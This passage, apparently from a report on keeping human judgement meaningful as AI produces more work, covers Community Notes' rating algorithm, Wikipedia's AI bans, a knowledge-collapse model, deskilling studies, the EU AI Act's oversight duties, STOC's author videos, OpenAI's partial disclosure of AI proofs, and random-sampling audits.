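None of this works if people who are supposed to judge independently ask a chatbot first without saying so. A journal can ask referees to write down their verdict before it shows them an AI review, but it can't reliably tell what they had already consulted.

### How Community Notes combines ratings

Community Notes, a system on the social network X, already combines AI writing with human judgement on a large scale. Contributors propose short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other contributors rate them. X shows a note to the public only if it gets enough support from people who usually disagree. The algorithm places contributors on a spectrum of opinion based on their past ratings (Mohammadi et al., 2026).

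The core of the algorithm is a formula that predicts how rater *u* will rate note *n*:

predicted rating = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

A rating is 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful. The first term, *μ*, is a baseline for all ratings, and *i*ᵤ adjusts for how generous or strict the rater is. The two *f* terms are the positions of the rater and the note on the spectrum of opinion, so their product is positive when both are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The remaining term, *i*ₙ, is the support for a note that neither generosity nor shared opinion can explain. The algorithm chooses all these values together to fit the ratings as closely as possible, with a penalty on large values. The standard threshold for showing a note, which dates from the algorithm's 2022 description, is an *i*ₙ of 0.40, but X also applies other tests.

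Suppose the baseline and the raters' generosity add up to 0.2, and that raters sit at either +1 or −1 on the spectrum. A note with *i*ₙ = 0.45 and *f*ₙ = 0 has a predicted rating of 0.65 from both sides. A second note, with *i*ₙ = 0.2 and *f*ₙ = 0.4, has a predicted rating of 0.8 from one side and 0 from the other. If 90% of the raters are on the side that likes the second note, its average rating is 0.72, higher than the first note's, but the algorithm still passes the first note and holds back the second.

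This is a practical way to deal with correlated errors. Agreement between people who normally disagree is better evidence than agreement between allies, because the two sides are less likely to share a mistake. But the algorithm can correct only for divisions it has learned from past ratings. If people on both sides ask the same chatbot whether a note is accurate and follow its answer, their ratings will look like agreement across the divide and raise *i*ₙ, even when the chatbot is wrong.

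### AI writers and human raters

X began allowing people to submit AI-written Community Notes in July 2025, according to Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, and the first arrived in September. R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026) analyses the first seven months. Twenty-four AI accounts wrote 31,464 notes, or 7.4% of the total. Raters found 18.0% of them helpful enough to show publicly, more than double the rate for notes written by people. These figures imply that AI wrote at least 14% of the notes shown publicly.

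The share then rose quickly, to about 11% in December and 18% in early January, according to Indicator. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of all visible notes. *Helpful Community Notes on X, by type of author*, a tracker built on X's public data, records a peak of 58.8% on 5 May.

These numbers show that a few AI accounts can write notes that people with different opinions accept, but not that AI notes are twice as accurate. Raters judge whether a note is helpful, and AI writers may choose posts that are easier to correct. The AI share can also rise because people write fewer notes. Indicator describes research that found that requests for notes, active contributors, new notes and ratings all declined in the three months after X launched its chatbot Grok. Some people may now ask Grok about a post instead of writing or requesting a note, although the timing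 alone can't prove this.

The drop in ratings matters most for whether people can keep up with AI, because raters on both sides must assess every note before the public sees it. AI accounts can produce as many notes as their owners pay for. If notes increase while ratings fall, more good notes will wait without enough ratings to pass.

Relying on eight accounts for half of the notes also risks leaving some false claims uncorrected. Raters can reject bad notes, but if the main AI writers overlook the same kind of false claim, there will be no note to rate and readers will have no sign that one is missing. The accounts are anonymous, so outsiders can't easily tell whether several of them use the same model.

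In February 2026 X gave AI a larger role in Community Notes. Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* describes "Collaborative Notes", in which an AI drafts a note when a contributor requests one. Other contributors rate the draft and suggest changes, and the system determines whether a new version is a meaningful improvement. People still supply the ratings, but they no longer fully control how the note changes in response.

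### Wikipedia's rules on AI text

Wikipedia made nearly the opposite choice. On 20 March 2026, English Wikipedia's volunteer editors accepted a policy against using language models to create articles, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. They voted 40 to 2, Information Age reported. Adair (2026) writes in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* that the earlier guideline prohibited only creating entire new articles with AI, while the new one also covers text that editors add to existing articles.

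Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) quotes Wikipedia's rule, which prohibits using language models to "generate or rewrite article content," with two exceptions. Editors may ask a model for basic copyedits to their own writing, provided they review the changes and the model adds no content of its own. They may also use a model to translate articles from other language editions.

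German Wikipedia had already adopted a broad ban in February, by a majority of almost two-thirds. According to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*, German Wikipedia also permits AI translation and AI help with finding errors and research.

Community Notes and English Wikipedia need different amounts of human work for each piece of AI text. A Community Note is short, and X keeps it from the public until enough people have rated it. Most Wikipedia edits appear immediately, and another editor may have to check a long passage against a dozen sources. One person with a chatbot can create hours of this work in a few minutes. 404 Media quotes an account of editors "being overwhelmed" by reports of problems with AI text in the months before the ban.

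A ban protects editors' time only if they can recognise AI text. According to the English guideline, some people naturally write in a similar style, so editors who rely on style alone will sometimes accuse someone who didn't use AI. Wikipedia also loses useful work, since the ban applies to well-sourced AI paragraphs as well as invented ones. With a rating system like X's, volunteers could keep the good paragraphs, but they would have to read every AI paragraph first.

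Wikipedia's rules cover who writes articles but let editors consult AI when judging them. Editors settle disputes by discussion, and several may ask the same chatbot whether a source is reliable before they comment. An article written entirely by people can therefore contain a mistake that several editors took from the same model.

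## Whether people keep the skill to judge

Referees, editors and raters can catch an AI system's mistakes only if they know enough to notice them. People mostly learn to judge work by doing similar work, so when AI takes over that work, fewer people may be able to check it later. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* adds that reliable answers give people less reason to understand a subject.

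### A model of knowledge collapse

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, show how a community could lose its shared knowledge even if everyone in it uses AI sensibly. In their model, a good decision needs two kinds of knowledge. General knowledge, such as how a disease works, is useful to everyone. Context-specific knowledge, such as one patient's symptoms, is useful only for the case at hand, and the model assumes that it is worth nothing without general knowledge. In each period, the same things happen:

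1. Each person decides how much effort to put into studying their own case. Every extra unit of effort costs more than the one before.
2. The effort teaches them about their case, which is their only reason for making it.
3. It also teaches them a little that other people could use. A programmer who tracks down a rare bug can post the solution on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. This helps others far more than it helps the programmer, so people ignore it when they decide how hard to work.
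4. An AI system advises each person about their own case. The more accurate its advice, the less people gain from studying the case themselves, so they make less effort and add less to shared knowledge.
5. The world changes, and some of the shared knowledge goes out of date.

The main equation gives the next period's stock of shared knowledge, *X*′, from the current stock, *X*:

1/*X*′ = 1/(*X* + *λIe*) + *Σ*²

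*X* is the precision of the community's knowledge of the general facts, defined as 1 divided by the variance of its best estimate. Each person puts in effort *e*, each unit of effort adds *λ* to *X*, and *I* is the number of people who pool what they learn. *Σ*² is how much the world changes in one period. Each period, the community adds what everyone has just learned, then loses some precision because the world has changed.

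Suppose *Σ*² is 0.1 and *X* is 5. The community then has to add 5 units each period to keep *X* at 5, since 1/10 + 0.1 = 1/5. If AI advice halves that contribution, *X* falls to 4.3 in the next period and eventually to 3.9. In the full model *X* falls further, because people with less general knowledge gain less from studying a case, so they make even less effort as shared knowledge shrinks.

### When the decline becomes a collapse

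Whether this spiral stops depends on the elasticity of effort, which is the percentage by which people cut their effort when the reward for it falls by 1%. A 10% drop in the reward reduces effort by 10% if the elasticity is 1, and by 34% if it is 4.

Four is also the critical elasticity in the model. Suppose shared knowledge, already scarce, falls to a quarter of its level. The effort needed to maintain it varies with *X*², so people need only a sixteenth as much. The reward for effort varies with the square root of *X*, so it halves. If the elasticity is 4, halving the reward also cuts effort to a sixteenth. If it is 5, effort falls to a thirty-second, which is too little to maintain shared knowledge, so it keeps shrinking towards zero. Acemoglu and colleagues call this knowledge collapse.

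When the elasticity is above 4, a community can end up with either plenty of shared knowledge or none, depending on whether it starts above or below a tipping point. More accurate advice raises the tipping point. Once the advice is accurate enough, every community loses all its shared knowledge, no matter how much it had at the start.

When the elasticity is below 4, there is no such trap, and shared knowledge settles at a lower but positive level. MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) gives professions with mandatory training as an example of this case. Even in this case, shared knowledge approaches zero as the advice approaches perfection.

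The critical value of the elasticity depends on the model's assumptions. In one extension, people's contributions to shared knowledge can shrink faster than their effort. If contributions vary with the square of effort, the critical value falls from 4 to 2. So measuring the elasticity would not be enough to tell whether a real profession is in danger.

### Why better advice can leave people worse off

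The table works through an example with an elasticity of 1, well below the critical value. People succeed only if they get both the general part and their own case right. An accuracy of 1 means that the AI's advice contains as much information about a case as people have before they study it. (Each unit of effort adds one more unit of information about the case, *λI* is 10, *Σ*² is 0.1, and effort costs *e*²/2.)

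| Accuracy of AI advice | Effort, compared with no AI | General part right | Own case right | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 94% | 72% | 68% |
| 1 | 46% | 89% | 85% | 76% |
| 2 | 22% | 82% | 92% | 76% |
| 5 | 2.5% | 58% | 99% | 58% |
| 10 | Under 0.1% | 26% | Over 99% | 26% |

Moderately accurate advice helps because people were weakest on their own cases. Once they get those right 92% of the time, better advice can't add much, while each further loss of shared knowledge does more damage than the last. It still makes sense for each person in the example to use the AI. Anyone who ignored it would do worse, since one person's extra effort makes no noticeable difference to what the community knows. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that welfare rises to a single peak and then falls as advice becomes more accurate, provided people start with enough information about their own cases.

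Better pooling always raises welfare in the model. If more people share what they learn, the same effort produces more shared knowledge, which makes effort more rewarding. Pooling also lowers the tipping point, but with strongly diminishing returns. For large communities, the accuracy at which collapse becomes unavoidable grows only with the logarithm of the number of people, *I*, so going from 100,000 people to a million raises it no more than going from 10,000 to 100,000.

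The equation adds up everyone's contributions, which is right only if people make independent errors. If thousands of programmers post the same wrong answer from one chatbot, pooling their posts would add much less than the model predicts.

### Which conclusions survive

Kallel and El Louadi (2026) object in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* that the result depends on an elasticity nobody has measured. It probably varies widely. Doctors and engineers have licences and reputations to protect, so they may keep learning even when AI gives them good answers. People who learn only to get a task done may stop quickly. Researchers could estimate the elasticity by comparing workplaces that adopt AI assistants at different times, but this would capture only short-run changes in observable contributions.

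The best evidence for the mechanism comes from Stack Overflow, where the number of questions fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, relative to comparable sites. Kallel and El Louadi point out that programmers may still be doing the same reasoning in private chats or company wikis. People would then be making as much effort as before, but the shift would still be harmful in the model, because knowledge in a private chat doesn't reach the shared stock.

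They also object that the model assumes AI can't create general knowledge, although AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, has done so. This objection is only partly fair, because Acemoglu and colleagues include an extension in which AI adds a fixed amount to shared knowledge each period. In that extension, shared knowledge never reaches zero, but it still falls as AI advice becomes more accurate.

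Even so, the objection seriously weakens the claim about welfare. Suppose AI adds one unit of shared knowledge per period in the worked example, about half of what people added before they had AI. With the most accurate advice, people then get both parts right 90% of the time instead of 26%, and better advice no longer makes them worse off. But AI-produced knowledge counts in the model only if people can use it, so most of OpenAI's October manuscripts would add very little until somebody works through them.

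One of the tests that Kallel and El Louadi propose doesn't fit the original model. They expect AI advice to get worse in fields where shared knowledge has declined, because AI systems learn from that knowledge. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, the accuracy of the advice is constant, so people's knowledge can collapse while the AI keeps giving excellent advice.

The remedy proposed by Acemoglu and colleagues is the weakest part of their argument. They calculate that the best policy would withhold AI advice until shared knowledge recovers, and then permanently limit how accurate it can be. As Kallel and El Louadi say, no company wants to make its product worse, and a country that acted alone would put itself at a disadvantage. Regulators would also struggle to define the accuracy they were limiting. Individual professions could more easily restrict how people use AI advice, but a hospital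 that deliberately gave its doctors worse advice would harm patients now for the sake of future ones.

Two conclusions still hold. The first is that people who get good advice have less reason to learn and will tend to learn less than would be best for everyone, because they ignore how their learning benefits others. The second is that better ways of pooling human knowledge are worth having whatever the elasticity is. But the model gives no reason to expect collapse in any particular field, and the case for limiting AI's accuracy fails if AI adds enough usable knowledge of its own.

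### Juniors who never learn and experts who train their replacements

In the model of knowledge collapse, people choose to learn less. Catalini and colleagues describe a different problem, in which people lose the chance to learn because firms automate the work that used to train them. They call this the "missing junior loop", and they model how fast a workforce gains experience as

*δ* × study^*γ* × (real work + *σ* × simulated work)^(1 − *γ*) − *d* × current experience.

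The first part is what people gain from study and practice, and the second is what they forget or what becomes outdated. *δ* and *d* set the speed of each. *γ* is the importance of theory, and *σ* is how realistic the simulations are, from 0 to 1.

Because the equation multiplies study by practice, no amount of study can entirely replace practice. If theory and practice matter equally (*γ* = 0.5) and a firm automates three-quarters of its junior work without replacing the lost practice, people gain experience half as fast, and in the long run the workforce has half as much. If simulations are half as realistic as the job, juniors need two hours of simulation for each hour of work they lose. Someone also has to pay for those hours, whereas juniors used to learn while doing work their employer could sell.

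Catalini and colleagues cite evidence that demand for entry-level workers has fallen in occupations exposed to AI. This is consistent with their argument, but a shortage of experts would appear only years later, when today's juniors would have become senior.

Simulation may suit peer review particularly well. Researchers already test AI reviewers on papers with planted errors, and trainee referees could review the same papers and immediately learn what they had missed. Ordinary refereeing rarely provides such clear feedback. Planted errors would do less to teach people which results are important, since experts disagree about that.

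The other mechanism, the "codifier's curse", affects people who are already experts. When a lawyer corrects a contract drafted by AI, the firm can record the correction and use it to train the next version of the AI. The lawyer is most valuable in unusual cases, but each recorded correction makes one more kind of case routine. An expert who refuses to take part gains little, because a competitor will probably supply similar corrections for pay.

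Experts keep their judgement after a firm records it, but fewer people may later spend ten years acquiring the same skill if pay falls. A firm could slow the loss of skill by using its recorded corrections to teach juniors. Catalini and colleagues present both mechanisms in a theoretical model and don't estimate the size of either.

### Losing skills that people already have

Some of the best evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI can mark suspicious growths on the screen. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń and colleagues examined how experienced doctors who had begun using AI routinely performed without it. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which a doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reports that this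 share fell from 28.4% to 22.4% in the study, which covered 19 doctors and 1,443 colonoscopies.

Missing a fifth of these cases would be serious. But Sánchez treats the result as a reason to investigate rather than an established effect, because a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other changes in the patients or the clinics as the cause.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies. The doctors worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found at least one growth of 5 mm or more.

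| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first and last phases. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error just excludes a decline as large as the one in the *Lancet* study, although the two studies counted different kinds of growths. AI hadn't helped these doctors find more growths, so they may never have relied on it much.

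The result for the inexperienced doctors is less clear. On average, they did their last-phase colonoscopies 17 months after their first-phase ones, so improvement from ordinary practice could have hidden some loss of skill. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest another reason for the disagreement. In the *Lancet* study, doctors were still using AI for some patients when the researchers tested them without it, whereas the clinics in Norway had taken the AI away. Doctors may pay less attention while they are used to having help and become attentive again once it is gone.

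That would be good news for a hospital whose AI system breaks down for a month. It is less reassuring for people who check AI, because they work with it every day and have to notice its mistakes while they are used to its help. Sánchez describes experiments in which doctors' accuracy fell sharply when the AI was wrong, and another in which wrong advice misled even physicians trained in AI. Those doctors may have kept all their skills but not used them.

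### Failing to form new skills

A doctor who loses a skill may recover it with practice, but someone who never learned it would have to learn it from the beginning. A failure to learn is also harder to detect than a loss of skill, because researchers have to compare people who trained with AI to similar people who trained without it.

The little evidence from medicine is fairly encouraging. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that doctors who learned colonoscopy with AI later performed better, but the study included only six doctors. In the lung-scan experiment at a Chinese teaching hospital, novices who had AI help only during training were later slightly more accurate by themselves than those who had none.

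*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Bastani and colleagues gave high-school students unrestricted access to GPT-4. The students solved more practice problems but did worse on later exams without it. A version that gave guidance like a tutor avoided this harm, so the effect on learning depended on the tool's design as well as access to it.

Two randomised trials of AI tutors reported in 2026 found gains of very different sizes. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) found the larger gain, among 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classes in Sierra Leone. Half the classes used the company's Gemini tutor in about half of their lessons for eight weeks. Teachers prepared the lessons, pairs of students worked with the tutor, and the class then discussed their work. Test scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations compared with ordinary lessons, enough to move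 an average student from the 50th percentile to the 60th.

The margin of error is wide, from 0.03 to 0.49. Students who were already good at mathematics gained far more. The estimates imply a gain of about 0.45 for a student who started one standard deviation above average, and about 0.06 for a student who started one standard deviation below. Google ran the trial on its own product, but an outside company, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote and administered the tests.

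Oreopoulos and Low studied 18 Tennessee middle schools over two years. Students who were behind in mathematics practised on Khan Academy, an online learning site, where they could open an AI tutor with one click. Their scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations per school year, about what one would expect from Khan Academy without the tutor, based on other studies.

The students hardly used the AI tutor. The median student messaged it on a third of practice days, and in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. The trial therefore shows that making an AI tutor available isn't enough, but not how much students would learn if they used one properly.

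In Sierra Leone, teachers organised the work, and students mainly sought direct answers in only 5% of their conversations with Gemini. This probably helped, but the two trials differ in many other ways, including length and what the comparison classes did, so comparing them can't prove it. A fairer test would give the same tutor to similar classes and vary only how teachers use it.

Test scores are also weak evidence of whether students can judge other people's work. Someone may solve equations well and still accept a wrong proof that is fluently written. Researchers could test this directly by giving worked solutions, some of them wrong, to students who learned with AI and students who learned without it, and asking which solutions they would trust.

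## Rules that make a human approval count

People qualified to judge a piece of work can still approve it without examining it. Requiring a person's signature on every AI-written review, diagnosis or code change helps only if that person has examined the work and can refuse to sign.

### How a sign-off becomes empty

Lack of time is the simplest cause. The 45 scientists who judged criticisms of papers for Kim and colleagues (2026) needed about nine and a half minutes per criticism. At that pace, an editor would need about eight hours to check the 51 comments that GPT-5.5 made on the average paper in Litvak's test. Some volunteer editors at *Organization Science* handle 250 manuscripts a year, which would take about 2,000 hours to check this way, the equivalent of a full-time job. A less thorough check would be quicker, but an editor who approves AI reviews in spare evenings still can't check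 most of what they contain.

People also defer to AI when they do have time. Boies Schiller Flexner's *Where Generative AI Goes Next* (2026), a law firm's commentary on an Oxford conference, uses the term "cognitive surrender" for the tendency of even clear-thinking people to rely blindly on AI. Experiments suggest that this deference is only partial. In the data from Berger and colleagues (2026), people abandoned a correct answer one time in five when given wrong advice, but they also rejected most of the advice that would have corrected them. A general warning to distrust AI could therefore make their decisions worse by leading them to reject even more good advice.

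An approver's track record may not show whether they check an AI system's work or simply defer to it. If the system is right 99% of the time, someone who approves everything without looking is also right 99% of the time, and a careful colleague who spends all day checking can have only a slightly better record.

Finally, the approver may have no power to refuse. When Berger and colleagues' tie-break procedure took the final say away from the first person, fewer correct answers survived when the AI was wrong. The procedure was still more accurate overall, so letting people overrule a machine can also make decisions less accurate. The comparison can't measure the effect of pressure at work, such as a manager who expects the code to ship by Friday whatever the reviewer thinks.

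### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act addresses some of these problems. Article 14 covers "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that sort job applicants or assess whether someone can repay a loan. Companies must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
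- stay aware of automation bias, the Act's term for relying too much on a machine;
- interpret the output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse the output;
- interrupt the system safely.

When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control. Article 26 also requires organisations using high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

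These articles cover the power to refuse fairly well. They are weaker on deference, because knowing about a bias doesn't remove it. In one experiment that Sánchez (2026) describes, wrong advice misled even physicians trained in AI. Neither article sets a minimum time per case or a maximum caseload, so a company could give an overseer a stop button and still assign them 500 decisions a day. The Act's list of high-risk uses does not include peer review, mathematics or most software approvals.

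These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that have their own safety rules, such as toys and lifts. On that timetable, no company has to comply with Article 14 yet.

### Authors who have to explain their papers

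Article 14 is about the person who oversees an AI system. Another approach is to make the person who submits the system's work answerable for it, which means that this person is named, can explain the work, and bears the consequences if it is wrong. The ACM Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, is trying to enforce this for its 2027 meeting.

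STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* gives the reason. AI tools make it much easier to solve important open problems without understanding the problem or the area, and authors who do so probably couldn't answer questions about their own results. The 99 members of the programme committee voted for several new rules, which they call experiments:

| Rule | What it tests | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
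| At most five submissions per author | Nothing about the paper; it limits what one person can send | More people can submit |
| Public papers with the authors' names | Whether authors will stake their reputation on the work | Some authors have no reputation in the field to lose, and reviewers may favour famous names |
| A video of 20–30 minutes | Whether an author can present the main ideas | Authors can rehearse a script, and nobody asks them questions |

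The video is the most direct test of understanding. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, AI may help with the slides and editing, but an author must appear on camera and give the talk. An author who learns an AI-produced proof well enough to explain it for half an hour has met the rule's purpose, even if a model found every step. But viewers can't tell from a recording whether the author understands the proof or has memorised a chatbot's explanation. STOC says it worries about speakers who can't answer basic questions, and ten minutes of live questions would test for that much better.

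The test can also exclude good papers. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they are allowed to reject a paper solely because the talk is poor, without considering its technical merits. That could hurt nervous speakers and people presenting in a second language. It is also hard to reconcile with the committee's statement that the paper is still the main thing under review.

STOC received about 800 submissions in each of the two previous years and expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027. Its public list showed 1,665, though the final number may be lower because STOC treats a paper as withdrawn if its authors didn't upload a video by 16 November. Submissions to two related conferences, SODA and ITCS, had grown by 50% and 66%. The limit of five papers didn't prevent rapid growth, but nobody knows how many more papers would have arrived without the rules.

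Watching every video once would take 555 to 833 hours, or six to eight hours per committee member. That is little time compared with reading the papers, since each member would have about 17 to read even if only one member read each paper. To make the reading easier, STOC's call for papers also requires authors to explain their main ideas within the first 10 to 12 pages, and the committee may reject a paper unreviewed if reviewers would have to reconstruct those ideas themselves. This rule shifts some of the work back to the authors, who can use AI to do it.

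Hiring committees can test understanding more thoroughly because they deal with far fewer people. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow's *How Will We Judge?* (2026) describes advice from a group of theory faculty. They urged hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, in addition to any earlier ones, and to test how well the candidate understands them. A committee can question five finalists at a whiteboard for an hour each, but 1,665 sets of authors are too many to question this way. The three-work limit also removes much of the reward for producing dozens of papers. However, committees may hire people who perform well under questioning over quieter candidates who understand more.

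Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), written after 32 mathematicians met in October, makes similar recommendations. It suggests that applicants submit explanatory videos or other evidence that they can communicate mathematics, and that departments give more credit for turning AI-produced proofs into readable ones. Unless a paper specifies who did what, its authors should collectively understand it in detail, and they keep that responsibility even if the work has passed a formal or AI check. The mathematicians admit that many of the changes they propose may temporarily add to the work of faculty, who already have too many papers to referee.

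### Rules for releasing proofs that nobody understands

STOC can ask authors to explain a paper, but an AI company may hold hundreds of proofs that none of its staff can explain. The nine-member Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) was founded in September 2026 to advise companies in this position. OpenAI had approached some of the future members about setting up an external advisory board, but they decided to form an independent group instead. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) writes that members are unpaid and, apart from confidentiality requirements, have signed nothing that limits what they can say in public.

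AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) draws on more than 600 responses from mathematicians. It first asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use. Its other recommendations apply if companies continue. If a mathematician fully understands a result, they should post a preprint, submit it to a journal and give talks, as mathematicians always have. If nobody understands it, the company should do much more, and pay for the work of understanding it.

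OpenAI's October release came a week later. The company said it had followed the group's guidelines, but it followed them only in part:

| AGMAI's recommendation | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Use a scholarly repository that no AI company controls | Used its own GitHub repository, and said it was looking for an alternative |
| Publish the model's name, prompts, reasoning, time and cost | Gave an average computing time, and reasoning summaries for 10 of 372 families, but no prompts or model name |
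| Say how many similar problems the model failed to solve | Reported that it had tried about 4,000 problems |
| Formalise proofs as far as possible | Had formal proofs for about a third of the problems at release, and added more later |
| Improve the citations and writing before release | Promised to do better next time |
| Fund efforts to understand the results, and let existing nonprofits distribute the money | Promised to fund workshops and conferences |

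Engadget reported that OpenAI withheld the prompts and the computing time for each problem. OpenAI also didn't name the model, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The missing prompts matter because OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, and a prompt can contain a great deal of human insight, such as a promising approach or a list of useful theorems. Andrew Sutherland of MIT said people should treat the single-prompt claim as unverified until they can use the model and replicate the results.

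The Association for Human Mathematics, which opposes AI in mathematics, accused OpenAI of overlooking the group's main request, according to The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’*. The accusation fairly describes how the company works, but OpenAI had reported many of the results before AGMAI made its request, and withholding them wouldn't have undone the testing.

These rules test how much a company discloses, and a company can follow the easy ones and skip the rest. AGMAI says on its website that it has no decision-making power at any company, but its involvement can still look like approval. Engadget described the breakthroughs as "confirmed" by the advisory group, while International Business Times reported that the group had not endorsed the findings.

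### Responsibility, disclosure and publishers' promises

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), by Alper, Barany and colleagues, sets out broader principles. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people have signed. It states that responsibility for the correctness of AI-assisted work, and for complete and accurate citations, "remains exclusively with the human authors," who should disclose which tools they used. It also says that professional organisations might require human descriptions of the central arguments, and should insist on peer-reviewed publication in addition to any press release or blog post.

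An author can accept responsibility for a paper and promise to correct any errors without being able to answer for its contents, or even explain a single lemma. The declaration also has no penalties. Rodrigo Ochigame, an anthropologist who helped write it, said in Gizmodo's *A New Declaration Warns AI Could Threaten the Foundations of Mathematics* that the working group published the text only after full consensus, and that disclosing the use of tools might be the easiest recommendation to implement. The blogger profbachman, in *The Leiden Declaration*, objects that the recommendations do more to preserve the culture of mathematics than its values. That criticism applies better to the defence of traditional publishing than to the rule about responsibility, which readers need however mathematicians publish.

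arXiv does impose a penalty. Each author is fully responsible for everything in a paper, and since May 2026 authors who leave in clear signs of unchecked AI text can receive a one-year ban, as Maruccia reported for the technology site TechSpot. Afterwards they must publish through a reputable peer-reviewed venue before they can return. The signs include leftover remarks from a chatbot, such as an offer to make further changes. Moderators can spot these quickly, and an author who didn't delete them probably didn't read the paper closely. But the rule catches only the most careless people, since anyone can delete such remarks without checking the mathematics.

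Disclosure rules depend on honesty. *AI Content Peer Review Strained as 100+ Publishers Act* (Blake, 2026) cites an analysis of 75,172 papers published since 2023, in which only about 0.1% explicitly disclosed AI use, far fewer than one would expect from how widely scientists use AI. The medical journals JCI and JCI Insight now require a disclosure statement in every published paper and promise that using AI carries no penalty, which removes one reason to lie (Jackson, Williams and colleagues, 2026, *AI policies for authors, reviewers, and editors*). The journals also prohibit reviewers from using AI, mainly to protect confidential manuscripts and because editors want the reviewers' own judgement, but they cannot verify that reviewers comply.

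On 12 November 2026, more than 100 university presses in 26 countries adopted a shared charter. Blake reports that they committed to keeping human judgement central to their use of AI and to prioritising rigorous peer review. *University Presses Unite as AI and Financial Pressures Threaten Scholarly Publishing* (Society for Scholarly Publishing, 2026) describes this as the first time university presses have united behind such a commitment. If many presses hold to it, a single press has less reason to save money by replacing its reviewers. But a press could keep a person in charge of every decision while doubling that person's workload. Authors could judge the promise better if each press published how many manuscripts its editors handle and how often they overrule an AI recommendation.

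Lovén (2026), in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, suggests tougher rules for licensed professions. A credential could make its holder strictly liable for any AI-produced work they sign, even if they were not careless. This would give the signer a strong reason to refuse doubtful work. The rule could fail if a firm pays someone with few assets to sign everything, because that person couldn't compensate the victims. Lovén also proposes certifying the whole process by which people and AI produce a piece of work, much as pilots need a separate rating for some types of aircraft. Certification would test the process before anything went wrong, but the certificate would go out of date whenever the firm switched to a new model.

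### How far random checks reach

Institutions that can't examine everything can examine a random sample. If a share *q* of all items contain an error, the chance that *n* randomly chosen items include at least one of them is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

When 1% of items contain an error, 299 items give a 95% chance of including one. The total hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so 299 items are about as informative about ten million papers as about 100,000. For small *q*, the sample needed is roughly 3/*q*:

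| Items with an error | Sample needed for a 95% chance | Working time at one hour per item |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | Under a week |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | Seven or eight weeks |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | A year and a half |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 300,000 | About 150 years |

These are the chances that the sample includes an error, but the reviewer also has to notice it. Human reviewers in the 2008 study of clinical trial reports found only 27% of the planted errors. At that rate, an institution would need to check about 1,100 items instead of 299 to have a 95% chance of detecting an error that affects 1% of items.

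Sampling works well for judging whether a large body of similar work is good enough when occasional errors do little damage and people can correct them later. A library could use it to decide whether to accept a batch of AI-written catalogue entries.

Sampling can also deter careless authors. Suppose arXiv randomly audited 5% of papers and banned authors who clearly hadn't checked their work. An author who posted 24 unchecked papers in a year, the most arXiv's cap allows, would have a 71% chance of at least one audit. An author who posted only one would have a 5% chance, so the cap and the audit would affect different authors.

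Sampling doesn't work for rare errors that do great harm. If one of 100,000 software changes contains a serious security flaw, a sample of 300 has a 0.3% chance of including it. To have a 95% chance, reviewers would need to check 95,000 changes. A company can do better by checking every change to the code that handles passwords and sampling the rest. But this helps only if the company knows where a dangerous flaw is likely to be, and an attacker would try to put it somewhere else.

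A company could also check whether approvers are really looking by planting known errors at random in the work they review, then removing them before they cause harm. Ten planted errors are enough to expose someone who approves everything, because a reviewer with even a 50% chance of catching each error would miss all ten only about once in a thousand tests. The test stops working if approvers learn to recognise the planted errors.

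### Whether people accept delegated judgement

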